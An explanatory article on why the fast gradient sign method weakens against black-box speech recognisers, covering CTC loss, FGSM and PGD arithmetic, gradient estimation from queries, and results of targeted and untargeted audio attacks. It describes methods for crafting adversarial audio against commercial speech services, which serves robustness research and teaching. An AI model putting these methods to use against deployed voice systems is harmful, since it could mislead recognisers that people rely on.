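# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks such as FGSM lose effectiveness against black-box audio models

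## What are FGSM, an adversarial example and a black-box audio model?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a very small change to a machine-learning model's input so that the model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for images, and other researchers soon applied it to audio. FGSM needs the gradient of the model's loss, which gives, for each element of the input, how fast the model's error would grow if that element increased slightly. Computing the gradient requires the model's internal weights. Companies that sell speech recognition over the internet normally keep those weights private, which makes their models black boxes to outsiders.

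### From sound wave to text

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into text. At the common sampling rate of 16 kHz, one second of speech is a list of 16,000 numbers, each recording the microphone signal at one instant. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses DeepSpeech, an open recogniser that takes these numbers as 16-bit integers, from −32,768 to 32,767. Many other papers rescale them to lie between −1 and 1.

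Some recent models take the raw samples directly, but the classic design compresses them first. *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems* (Zhan, Tan et al., 2022) describes the usual steps. The software boosts the high frequencies, which carry little energy in speech, and cuts the wave into slices of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), short enough that the sound hardly changes within one. It fades each slice at the edges and applies a Fourier transform, which converts the samples into the amount of energy at each frequency. It then pools the energies into bands on the mel scale, which follows human hearing, with narrow bands for low frequencies and wide ones for high. The logarithms of these band energies, laid side by side for all the slices, form a mel spectrogram, which many neural networks take as input. Other networks use one more transform, which reduces each slice to a dozen or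 so numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek et al., 2022) calls MFCCs probably the most popular speech feature.

DeepSpeech works with 50 slices per second of speech. Its neural network processes them in order, passing a running summary from each slice to the next. For each slice, it outputs a probability for every letter from a to z, for the space, and for a special blank symbol. One second of speech therefore produces 1,400 probabilities, 28 per slice, which still have to be converted into text.

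Turning the probabilities into text requires a rule, because nobody knows in advance how many slices a letter will fill. A drawn-out "a" might cover eight. The rule merges each run of identical symbols into one, then deletes the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". The blank preserves double letters. Hannun (2017) points out in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that without a blank between the two l's, "hello" would collapse to "helo".

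The same rule underlies the CTC loss (connectionist temporal classification), a score for how badly the network's output fits a given text. Suppose a recording has just three slices, the correct text is "ab", and the network gives these probabilities:

| Slice | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Five sequences of length three collapse to "ab": "aab", "abb", "ab–", "a–b" and "–ab". The probability of each is the product of its three entries in the table. For "a–b" that is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256, and the other four have probabilities of 0.192, 0.192, 0.024 and 0.024. Their sum, 0.688, is the probability of the text "ab", and the CTC loss is minus its natural logarithm, about 0.37. A perfect fit would give a loss of zero. Real recordings have far more alignments (nearly 10⁴⁰ in Hannun's example of 100 slices and 50 characters),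 but an algorithm that merges alignments as soon as they reach the same point computes the sum quickly.

The loss consists of sums and products, so it has a derivative with respect to every probability in the table. Carlini and Wagner backpropagated that derivative through the network and the MFCC-style front end to the individual audio samples to get the gradient that FGSM requires.

The last stage, decoding, searches for the most likely text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each slice and then collapses the sequence, which here turns "a–b" into "ab". It can miss the most likely text when several weaker alignments have a higher combined probability than the single strongest one. Many systems therefore use beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and often uses a language model as well. Carlini and Wagner tuned some of their altered recordings for a greedy decoder,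 and a beam-search decoder often returned text that was close to the intended phrase but didn't match it exactly.

CTC is one of two main designs for recognisers built as a single network. The other, which Huynh and colleagues call attention-based, produces the text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. Its loss is different but also has a gradient. Audio classifiers are simpler than either design. For example, a keyword model trained on Google's Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of 35 words, gives one probability per word and does not need to align its output with the audio. A speaker recognition model returns an identity, or a score for how well a voice matches a stored one.

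### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. The change is called the perturbation. For one second of speech stored as 16,000 numbers, the perturbation is another 16,000 small numbers, each added to the corresponding original. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes these as evasion attacks, meaning that the attacker changes the input to a finished model and doesn't interfere with its training.

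An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular output chosen by the attacker. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a car that receives the command "Accelerate!" and recognises "Decelerate!". An untargeted attack on a keyword model causes a real failure, since every error is a wrong word, but on a speech recogniser the error can be trivial. Carlini and Wagner dismiss untargeted errors on speech as "usually not interesting", because turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" gains an attacker very little. They counted an attack as successful only when the output matched the chosen phrase exactly. A success rate for speech is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was targeted.

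### One step along the gradient

FGSM follows from a single approximation. Write x for the recording, y for its correct text and L(x, y) for the loss. Write g for the gradient of L with respect to x, with one entry gᵢ per audio sample. If the attacker adds a small perturbation δ, the loss changes roughly as it would if it were a straight-line function of the samples:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

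The attacker wants the right-hand side to be as large as possible, subject to a limit: no sample may move by more than ε, a small number fixed in advance. Each term in the sum can then be settled separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the sample by the full ε; where gᵢ is negative, to lower it by the full ε. Either way the term contributes ε times the absolute value of gᵢ. The attack is therefore

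x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

where ∇L is the usual notation for the gradient and "sign" replaces each entry by +1, −1 or, if it is exactly zero, 0. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

For a recording of three samples with gradient (0.5, −2, 1) and ε = 0.01, the FGSM perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.01 × (0.5 + 2 + 1) = 0.035. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries because the limit applies to each sample separately, so the predicted rise is largest when every sample changes by the full ε. A step in the direction of the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry just meets the limit, would be (0.0025, −0.01, 0.005), with a predicted rise of only about 0.026.

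For a targeted attack the attacker computes the loss for the desired text t and moves the other way, so as to lower it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why such tiny changes matter. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by ε × m × n. Because ε stays fixed as n grows, many imperceptible changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. A second of audio sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000 inputs. The effects of random noise at the same loudness mostly cancel out, because the signs of the noise are unrelated to the signs of the gradient.

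The calculation is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1. They argued that the approximation would still work for deep networks, because designers build them to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. It worked well on images, where the same ε gave an error rate of 89.4% on a deeper network trained on handwritten digits. The linear approximation is less accurate for speech recognisers.

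### Many small steps

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original recording, and uses it for the whole step to x′. An iterative gradient attack takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new position, and repeats. The best-known version is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) applies PGD to a waveform in 100 sign steps. After each step, the software clips the accumulated perturbation to between −ε and ε, and the audio to between −1 and 1. The final perturbation therefore stays within the same limit as one from FGSM. PGD takes longer to compute because every step needs a new forward and backward pass through the network.

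The Carlini and Wagner attack is also iterative, but it minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target text. The attacker then lowers the limit on loudness until no solution remains. On DeepSpeech, the attack ran for up to 5,000 steps per recording.

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) compares FGSM, which takes one step, with PGD, which takes many, on images of handwritten digits. The small network it tested classified 98.63% of unaltered digits correctly. FGSM with ε = 0.15 reduced accuracy to 60.20%, and 20 steps of PGD with the same ε reduced it to 32.47%. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was nearly the same under both attacks (97.67% for FGSM and 97.58% for PGD), as one would expect if the straight-line approximation is good close to the original input and gets worse further out.

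FGSM now serves mainly as a baseline. Hummel and colleagues describe it as a baseline for benchmarks and teaching that needs little compute and is easy to understand. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) compares FGSM and PGD with a newer method on audio classifiers. Sources disagree about which attack is the most common. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, names FGSM, while *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says it is "arguably" PGD. Both agree that PGD is stronger, so withstanding FGSM alone is weak evidence that a model is robust.

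### How loud, and how wrong

Papers on audio attacks usually report the loudness of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of speech power to perturbation power. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the perturbation, and at 30 dB it has 1,000 times. Recent work on speech models uses SNRs around 30 dB. *TransferBreaker* (2026) allows attacks an SNR of 27 dB, and *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses 30 dB.

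FGSM's ε is easy to convert to a signal-to-noise ratio because the method changes practically every sample by exactly ε, so the perturbation's root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude is also ε. If the samples run from −1 to 1 and the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1, then ε = 0.01 gives 20 dB, and 30 dB requires an ε of about 0.003. The same ε gives a lower ratio for quieter speech.

A perturbation can be audible even when the SNR is high, because the ratio averages over the whole recording. FGSM adds as much noise to the pauses as to the vowels, and a listener may easily notice a hiss in a pause that a loud vowel would have covered. The 2026 paper that uses 30 dB acknowledges that overall SNR does not guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible, and also tests an attack shaped to human hearing.

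Carlini and Wagner's decibel figures compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the original audio. Their average of −31 dB means the perturbation's peak is 31 dB below the peak of the speech. Zhan and colleagues list the range from that experiment as an SNR of 15 to 45 dB, which treats peaks as if they were average power.

The standard measure of damage to the transcript is the word error rate (WER). To calculate it, researchers align the output with the correct text, count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divide the total by the number of words in the correct text. "Test sentense" for "test sentence" has one substitution in two words, a WER of 50%. Insertions can push WER above 100%. If the speaker said "stop" and the output is "the shop is", one substitution and two insertions over one word give 300%. WER suits untargeted attacks, but it weights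 all errors equally, so a harmless misspelling counts as much as a lost "not". For targeted attacks, researchers generally report the share of recordings that produced the chosen phrase. Some papers abbreviate this attack success rate to ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition.

### What the attacker can see

"Black-box" describes the attacker's access more than the model itself. The same recogniser can be white-box to the engineers who built it and black-box to a paying customer. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data, which FGSM does not need. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights and has at most the model's outputs. A query is an input sent to the model together with the output it returns.

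NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights. Knowing only the architecture gives no advantage over black-box access when running FGSM on the target itself, because the gradient depends on the weights.

A black-box attacker with score access receives probabilities or confidences along with the model's output, while one with decision-only access receives just the final text or label. For speech recognisers, Zhan and colleagues describe the black-box attacker as getting either the transcript or the confidence levels of the top few candidates. Even those confidence levels provide much less information than the 1,400 probabilities that DeepSpeech computes for a second of speech, and an attacker with only a few candidate scores generally cannot work out the exact CTC loss for a chosen phrase.

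## What does FGSM lose when the model is hidden?

The FGSM formula needs the recording x, its correct text y, the limit ε and the gradient. An attacker who can't see inside the recogniser lacks only the gradient. Computing it requires the model's weights and the values the model produces internally as it processes the recording, and a commercial speech service returns neither.

### Why the gradient requires the weights

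Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus to the network one layer at a time. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) divides the calculation into two phases. The software first runs the network forwards and records every intermediate value. It then works backwards from the loss to the audio samples, calculating at each layer how much the loss would change if each of that layer's inputs changed slightly. FGSM adjusts the input using the same procedure that developers use to adjust a model's weights during training.

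A toy network with two audio samples and two internal units shows what goes into a backward step. The units compute

u₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = −x₁ + 3x₂

Each unit outputs its value if positive and zero otherwise. The loss is twice the first unit's output plus the second's. For the input (0.3, 0.2), the units have the values 0.4 and 0.3, and the loss is 1.1. The gradient is 2 × (2, −1) + 1 × (−1, 3) = (3, 1), so FGSM would raise both samples. For the input (0.1, 0.3), the first unit's value is −0.1, so it outputs zero. The gradient is then (−1, 3), so FGSM would lower the first sample, even though the weights are the same.

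An outsider who submits (0.1, 0.3) learns at most that the loss is 0.8. A different model, 11x₁ − x₂, also gives 0.8 for that input, but its gradient is (11, −1), with both signs reversed, so FGSM would perturb the input in the opposite direction. The outsider therefore can't determine the FGSM perturbation from one loss value, however precise.

One step that blocks backpropagation is enough to stop an attacker from computing the gradient with respect to the audio. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier group that could make adversarial spectrograms but not adversarial audio, because it had no way to backpropagate through the step that turns audio into a spectrogram. Carlini and Wagner later found a way to pass gradients through this step. When the whole model is hidden, the attacker cannot backpropagate through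 any of its steps.

An attacker therefore cannot compute FGSM on a hidden model, which is different from the attack being weak. When a paper reports FGSM against a black-box model, the gradient came from another source.

The attacker also loses an efficient way to compute slopes. According to Baydin and colleagues, computing them with a backward pass typically takes two or three times as many operations in total as running the function once, however many inputs there are. *A Brief Introduction to Automatic Differentiation for Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the main drawback is memory use, because the software has to keep all the intermediate values until the pass is complete. The model's owner can get all 16,000 slopes for a second of speech this way, while an outsider has to measure slopes through queries, which takes far more computation.

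### What the model's answers leave

An attacker who can see the model's scores can still estimate the hidden gradient. A network's scores vary smoothly with the audio, apart from slight kinks where internal units switch on or off. The attacker can therefore nudge the recording in some direction and estimate the slope in that direction from the change in score. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) treat estimating the gradient from loss values alone as the central problem of black-box attacks.

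Taori and colleagues treated DeepSpeech as a black box but read its full output for every slice of audio and used it to compute the CTC loss for the chosen text. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), Zheng, Jiang and colleagues object that closed services do not give outsiders this output. If a service does report a confidence score but rounds it to two decimal places, a small enough change to the audio will not change the reported score.

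A transcript hides much more. In the three-slice example from the previous section, the network's most probable symbols are "a", blank and "b", giving the text "ab" and a CTC loss of 0.37. Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of "b" in the third slice from 0.8 to 0.5, and raises "a" to 0.3 and the blank to 0.2. The loss roughly doubles to 0.77, and someone running FGSM with access to the model would see that increase. But "b" is still the most probable symbol in its slice, so a greedy decoder still returns "ab". The text changes to "aa" only when "a" becomes more probable than "b".

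The rule for collapsing symbols makes the output even less sensitive to changes in the input. If "a" became more probable than the blank in the second slice, the sequence would change from "a–b" to "aab", but the transcript would still be "ab".

The transcript therefore stays constant over small changes to the audio and jumps at certain boundaries. Its derivative with respect to the audio is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe the same problem for image classifiers that return only a label. The attacker's loss becomes a step function, and comparing the answers to two nearby inputs usually gives no difference. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) adds that a small change alters the label only if the input is already right beside a boundary. Since the sign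 of zero is zero, putting this derivative into the FGSM formula gives x′ = x, the original recording.

Scoring the transcripts by word error rate doesn't give FGSM a usable gradient. The rate can take many values, but it changes only when a word in the transcript changes, so most small changes to the audio leave it the same.

The boundaries still carry information. Cheng and colleagues point out that the distance from the original input to the boundary in a given direction usually varies continuously with that direction. An attacker can find this distance by moving the input that way until the model's answer changes. This takes many queries per direction, whereas an attacker who could see the model's scores could estimate a slope with two.

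Decision-only access is common. Zheng and colleagues name Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and Jingdong as companies whose speech services returned only the final text or speaker. Some products offer even less access. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) lists no programming interface for Apple's Siri or Samsung's Bixby.

### What wrong signs cost

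The attacker could guess the signs of the gradient and run FGSM with the guess. To see how much of the attack would survive, write sᵢ for the guessed sign of entry i, either +1 or −1. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, start from the same straight-line approximation as FGSM:

predicted gain = ε × (s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ)

An entry with the right sign adds |gᵢ| to the sum, and an entry with the wrong sign subtracts |gᵢ|. Let G be the total of all the absolute values, and let q be the share of G that belongs to entries with the right sign. The right entries add qG and the wrong ones subtract (1 − q)G, so

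predicted gain = ε × (2q − 1) × G

True FGSM has q = 1 and gains εG. A guess with q = 0.75 gains half as much, and one with q = 0.55 gains a tenth as much. At q = 0.5 the gains and losses cancel, and below 0.5 the perturbation is predicted to help the model.

The share q is measured by weight, not by the number of entries. In the previous section's example, the gradient was (0.5, −2, 1) and the full gain was 0.035. A guess that gets only the second sign right still gains 0.005, because that entry holds more than half of the weight, while a guess that gets only that sign wrong loses 0.005.

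An attacker who knows nothing can only pick each sign by tossing a coin. For one second of speech with 16,000 gradient entries, all of size 1, the correct signs give a sum of 16,000. Random signs give a sum that is zero on average and typically about √16,000 ≈ 126 away from it. That is 0.8% of the full gain, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. Guessing works even less well on longer recordings, because the typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of samples. For five seconds, it is about 0.35% of the full gain.

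Trying many random patterns and keeping the best one does not help much either. With 16,000 equal entries, a random pattern has less than a one in 10³⁶ chance of reaching even q = 0.55. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a number of random patterns that is proven to be enough for a given alignment with the gradient, and this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

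FGSM with a poor gradient is therefore close to adding noise, and noise does far less damage than FGSM at the same loudness. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, measured both on two speech recognisers, using 100 recordings of read English. They tested random noise as a possible defence, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives it the same average power as an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.01. The word error rates were:

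| Recogniser | Unaltered audio | Random noise | FGSM with the model's own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 20.9% | 77.9% |
| Espresso Transformer | 4.4% | 11.9% | 65.3% |

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network on inputs with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. This gave almost no protection against FGSM, which takes each sign from the gradient. The attack still caused an error rate of 86.2%, only about three percentage points less than without this training.

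### Limits of the linear calculation

The calculation gives the change in the loss, but whether an attack succeeds depends on the model's output. If the full FGSM gain is many times what is needed to cross a decision boundary, a small part of it can be enough. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs with a single step at ε = 0.05. They set a randomly chosen 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random, which makes q about 0.6 and keeps about a fifth of the predicted gain. The classifier still got more than 60% of the images wrong. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set only the signs of the largest 30% of gradient entries correctly, the classifier got about 70% of the images wrong in each of three collections.

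These were untargeted attacks on classifiers. A targeted attack on speech has to change many slices in a coordinated way, so a fifth of the gain is less likely to be enough. It is harder to judge from the arithmetic alone how far the image result carries over to untargeted errors in transcripts.

Noise also does more harm than the calculation predicts. In Żelasko and colleagues' experiment, random noise added 10 percentage points to DeepSpeech 2's error rate, which is about 15% of what FGSM added, not the predicted 0.8%. One reason is that the straight-line approximation ignores curvature. If the loss curves upwards around the recording, steps in opposite directions can both raise it, so the effects of random noise no longer cancel. Loud noise can also drown out the speech.

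Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared white noise with a 200-step PGD attack on Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser. The attack had an SNR of 40 dB, while the noise needed an SNR of about 0 dB, or 100 times the amplitude, to do similar damage. For the smallest English model, the word error rates were 89.6% with the noise and 87.8% with the attack. For the largest model, they were 32.6% and 34.1%. The linear calculation gives a similar ratio of 126 for one second of audio, but the agreement is partly luck, because PGD is stronger than FGSM and noise as loud as the speech is far outside the range where a linear approximation is good.

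The figure of 126 also assumes that all gradient entries are the same size. If 160 of the 16,000 entries were equal in size and the rest were zero, random signs would typically get about 13 out of 160, or 8% of the full gain. Attackers use a gradient from another model because its signs can agree with the target's more often than chance if the two models have learned similar features.

### Three ways to replace the gradient

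An attacker can compute the gradient on a substitute model, without querying the target, and hope that the result transfers. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), for example, creates its audio by raising the loss of a public recogniser, without contacting the target. The value of q then depends on how closely the two models' gradients agree.

An attacker can estimate the gradient by sending slightly altered recordings to the target model and calculating slopes from its outputs. This works best when the model returns scores, although Cheng and colleagues made it work with labels by estimating the slope of the distance to the decision boundary. The attacker gets information about the target model itself, but every measurement requires queries.

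The remaining approach doesn't use the gradient. The attacker tries changes, keeps the ones that work better and repeats. Zheng and colleagues used this kind of evolutionary search on services that return only a final decision. The search can also change how speech is synthesised instead of altering individual audio samples. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) describes a method that blends a text-to-speech model's internal representations of speech sounds, so that the model speaks a sentence in a way the recogniser gets wrong. The method had a 98% success rate without gradients.

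*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) instead sorts audio attacks by the information they use, from gradients through scores and final decisions to none. The two classifications don't match exactly, since a search can use either scores or decisions.

Many attacks combine methods. Taori and colleagues began with an evolutionary search and switched to gradient estimation once the transcript was within two character edits of the target phrase. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* uses a substitute model's gradient to guide its queries to the target model. A search can also approximate gradient information by itself. Liu and colleagues analysed a search that flips groups of signs and keeps a flip only if it brings the decision boundary closer. They proved that, given enough queries, it approaches the sign pattern that FGSM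 would compute from the weights.

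## Does FGSM work on speech recognition when the model is open?

An attacker with full access to a speech recogniser's weights can use FGSM to make the transcript wrong, but almost never to turn it into a chosen sentence. Attacks that take hundreds or thousands of small steps can produce the chosen sentence on the same models, so hidden weights do not fully explain FGSM's poor record on speech.

### Computing the gradient through the front end

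In January 2018, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether an attacker could compute the gradient. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) wrote that the layers that compute the spectrogram and the MFCCs are not differentiable. They concluded that FGSM and similar attacks do not apply directly to recognisers that use MFCCs, and used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. Carlini and Wagner, however, differentiated through layers of this kind and used the gradient to attack DeepSpeech.

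Carlini and Wagner were right, because every step from samples to MFCCs has a usable derivative:

| Step | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting high frequencies | Subtract a fixed fraction of the previous sample | Constant |
| Slicing and fading | Copy samples and multiply by fixed weights | Constant |
| Fourier transform | Fixed weighted sums, a and b, for each frequency | Constant |
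| Energy | a² + b² | 2a and 2b |
| Mel bands | Fixed weighted sums | Constant |
| Logarithm | ln E | 1/E |
| Final transform to MFCCs | Fixed weighted sums | Constant |

The chain rule multiplies these derivatives together. The only problem is that 1/E is undefined when a band has zero energy. Software usually avoids this by adding a tiny constant to E.

However, Alzantot and colleagues had run into the problem that the code that computes MFCCs may not support backpropagation. The network takes MFCCs as its input, so training it never requires the gradient of this front end. If the code doesn't support backpropagation, an attacker has to rewrite it. Żelasko and colleagues did so for their Transformer recogniser, adding feature extraction that passes gradients back to the waveform.

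Some other operations have no useful derivative. MP3 compression rounds numbers, so its output stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner got round this by computing the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged. They write that individual steps were probably wrong but that the errors averaged out, though the perturbation was about 15 dB louder. FGSM takes only one step, so its errors can't average out. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* also uses approximate gradients, to attack recognisers that first pass the audio through a neural network that compresses sound, called a neural codec.

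### Attacks on the features

Some earlier attacks computed the gradient only as far back as the audio features. *Houdini* (Cisse et al., 2017) attacked a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2 that takes spectrograms as input. Backpropagating to that input shows how to change the spectrogram, but the attacker still has to turn the altered spectrogram into sound. This is difficult because a spectrogram of energies omits the phase, which is each wave's position in its cycle. Neighbouring slices of the spectrogram also share samples, since each slice lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10, so altering one slice may produce a spectrogram that doesn't match any possible sound.

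Cisse and colleagues' paper reports results on audio, although Taori and colleagues described the work as stopping at spectrograms. About 100 people listened to pairs of clips and could tell the altered clip from the original only 53.73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In describing the speech experiments, Cisse and colleagues don't explain how they turned the altered spectrograms back into sound.

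Reconstructing audio from MFCCs is harder still, because they reduce hundreds of samples to a few dozen numbers at most. Alzantot and colleagues suggested trying it as a future white-box attack. Gong and Poellabauer (2017) found in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* that converting speech to MFCCs and back, with no adversarial change, distorted the audio more than the perturbations that reduced their classifiers to guessing. Ten listeners judged only 6% of the rebuilt clips natural, compared with 100% of clips with a perturbation added directly to the waveform.

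### A thousand chosen sentences

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 recordings in the test set of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech, and chose ten wrong sentences at random for each. They ran their iterative attack on each pair of recording and sentence for up to 5,000 steps, adjusting the whole recording at once.

All 1,000 attacks succeeded, and DeepSpeech returned exactly the chosen text each time. The average of 31 dB mentioned earlier means that the perturbation's peak amplitude was about one thirty-fifth of the speech's. Each extra character in the target made the perturbation roughly 0.1 dB louder. One example took about an hour to generate on a single graphics card, though running ten at once cut the time to a few minutes each.

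Carlini and Wagner made the perturbations quieter by changing the loss function. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already returns "ABCX", making the "A" more like an "A" still lowers the CTC loss, although only the "X" needs to change. Their loss stops decreasing for a slice of audio once the desired symbol is the most probable one there. Against a greedy decoder, this reduced the perturbation's average peak from 31 dB below the speech to 38 dB below it.

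Houdini also used repeated steps for its targeted attacks, with much less success. When the target sounded like the original speech, the output moved towards it. For example, aiming for "a green thank saint frenzier" gave "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different, the output was wrong but often not close to the target.

### Why one step levels off

Carlini and Wagner compared two straight paths from a recording. One led to an adversarial example that their iterative attack had found, and the other went equally far in the FGSM direction. At first the CTC loss fell faster along the FGSM path, as the straight-line approximation predicts, but it soon levelled off well above 10, roughly the value at which DeepSpeech returned the target sentence. Along the other path, the loss kept falling until the attack succeeded.

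They blamed the nonlinearity of the MFCC calculation and of DeepSpeech's LSTM layers, which pass information from each slice of audio to the next. A single frequency band shows how the front end alone can mislead a large step. Suppose the sound in the band has an amplitude of 0.001 and the attacker wants to lower its log energy, which is 2 ln A plus a constant, where A is the amplitude. The slope is 2/A, or 2,000:

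| Change in amplitude | Predicted change in log energy | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | −0.2 | −0.21 |
| −0.002 | −4 | 0 |
| −0.01 | −20 | +4.4 |

The second change turns the wave upside down without changing its energy. The third produces an inverted wave nine times as large as the original, with 81 times the energy. An iterative attack would recompute the slope before overshooting very far, but FGSM uses only its first estimate. Quiet bands and pauses are most prone to this error because a small perturbation is large relative to the sound already there.

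Recurrent layers can't be the whole explanation. Żelasko and colleagues tested DeepSpeech 2, which has recurrent layers, and a Transformer, which lets each slice draw on all the others directly. They designed each attack to make the model output a random target sentence about as long as the true one. With FGSM, the word error rate against the target sentence stayed close to 100% on both models. Seven steps of PGD did no better. A much longer attack reduced the error rate to 5.1% on DeepSpeech 2 and 4.0% on the Transformer.

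On DeepSpeech 2, the longer attack started with a limit of 0.01 per sample and then lowered it. FGSM and PGD failed at 0.01 and at louder settings, so loudness doesn't explain the difference. On the Transformer, the longer attack started with a limit of 0.75, which makes the comparison less clear.

Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, part of the documentation for a robustness-testing platform, shows how many iterations a targeted attack can need. On DeepSpeech 2, the word error rate was 63% after 100 iterations, 20% after 200 and 11% after 400. Because the rate falls with more iterations, it presumably measures how far the model's transcript is from the target text.

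Thousands of steps are not always enough either. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran a 5,000-step Carlini and Wagner attack on seven recognisers, using 100 recordings of read English. The attack produced the target sentence every time on the five Transformer-based models, at an SNR of 32 to 40 dB. On the two LSTM models, it succeeded for 66% and 91% of recordings, with much louder perturbations. That fits the suspicion about recurrent layers, but they also found that untargeted PGD degraded the LSTM models more than the Transformers. They call the two results hard to reconcile.

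### Untargeted errors

Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM could still make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase, although iterative attacks did so with less distortion. Żelasko and colleagues measured this damage against the correct transcript. In the table, each cell gives the word error rate under FGSM and then under seven-step PGD:

| Recogniser | No attack | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
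|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 14.5% / 15.2% | 34.6% / 46.4% | 77.9% / 97.5% | 100.0% / 111.5% |
| Transformer | 4.4% | 4.7% / 4.7% | 10.2% / 7.9% | 65.3% / 22.6% | 108.0% / 97.3% |
| Transformer without label smoothing | 4.1% | 4.4% / 4.9% | 8.3% / 11.5% | 22.2% / 58.6% | 99.3% / 108.2% |

FGSM made both recognisers nearly useless at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.001, which is 20 dB quieter, the standard Transformer still got about nine words in ten right.

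Single-step FGSM also did more damage to that Transformer than seven-step PGD. Its developers had trained it with label smoothing, which trains a network to assign a little probability to every wrong symbol. When Żelasko and colleagues retrained it without label smoothing, PGD became the stronger attack again. They did not test PGD with more steps on the original model, so FGSM's advantage may hold only against very short iterative attacks.

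The choice of loss also limits FGSM. Word error rate has no usable gradient, so the attacker raises the CTC loss and hopes that more words will come out wrong. Cisse and colleagues designed a loss that follows the error rate more closely. It multiplies the word error rate of the current output by a smooth measure of how close the model is to scoring the correct text above that output. With the smallest perturbation they tested, attacks using this loss caused 2.3 times the word error rate of attacks using the CTC loss.

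### Audio classifiers

An attack on a classifier only has to change one label, which ought to suit FGSM. Gong and Poellabauer tested FGSM on recordings of acted conversations, cut or padded to six seconds. They applied it twice in succession, so their results are not strictly for a single-step attack.

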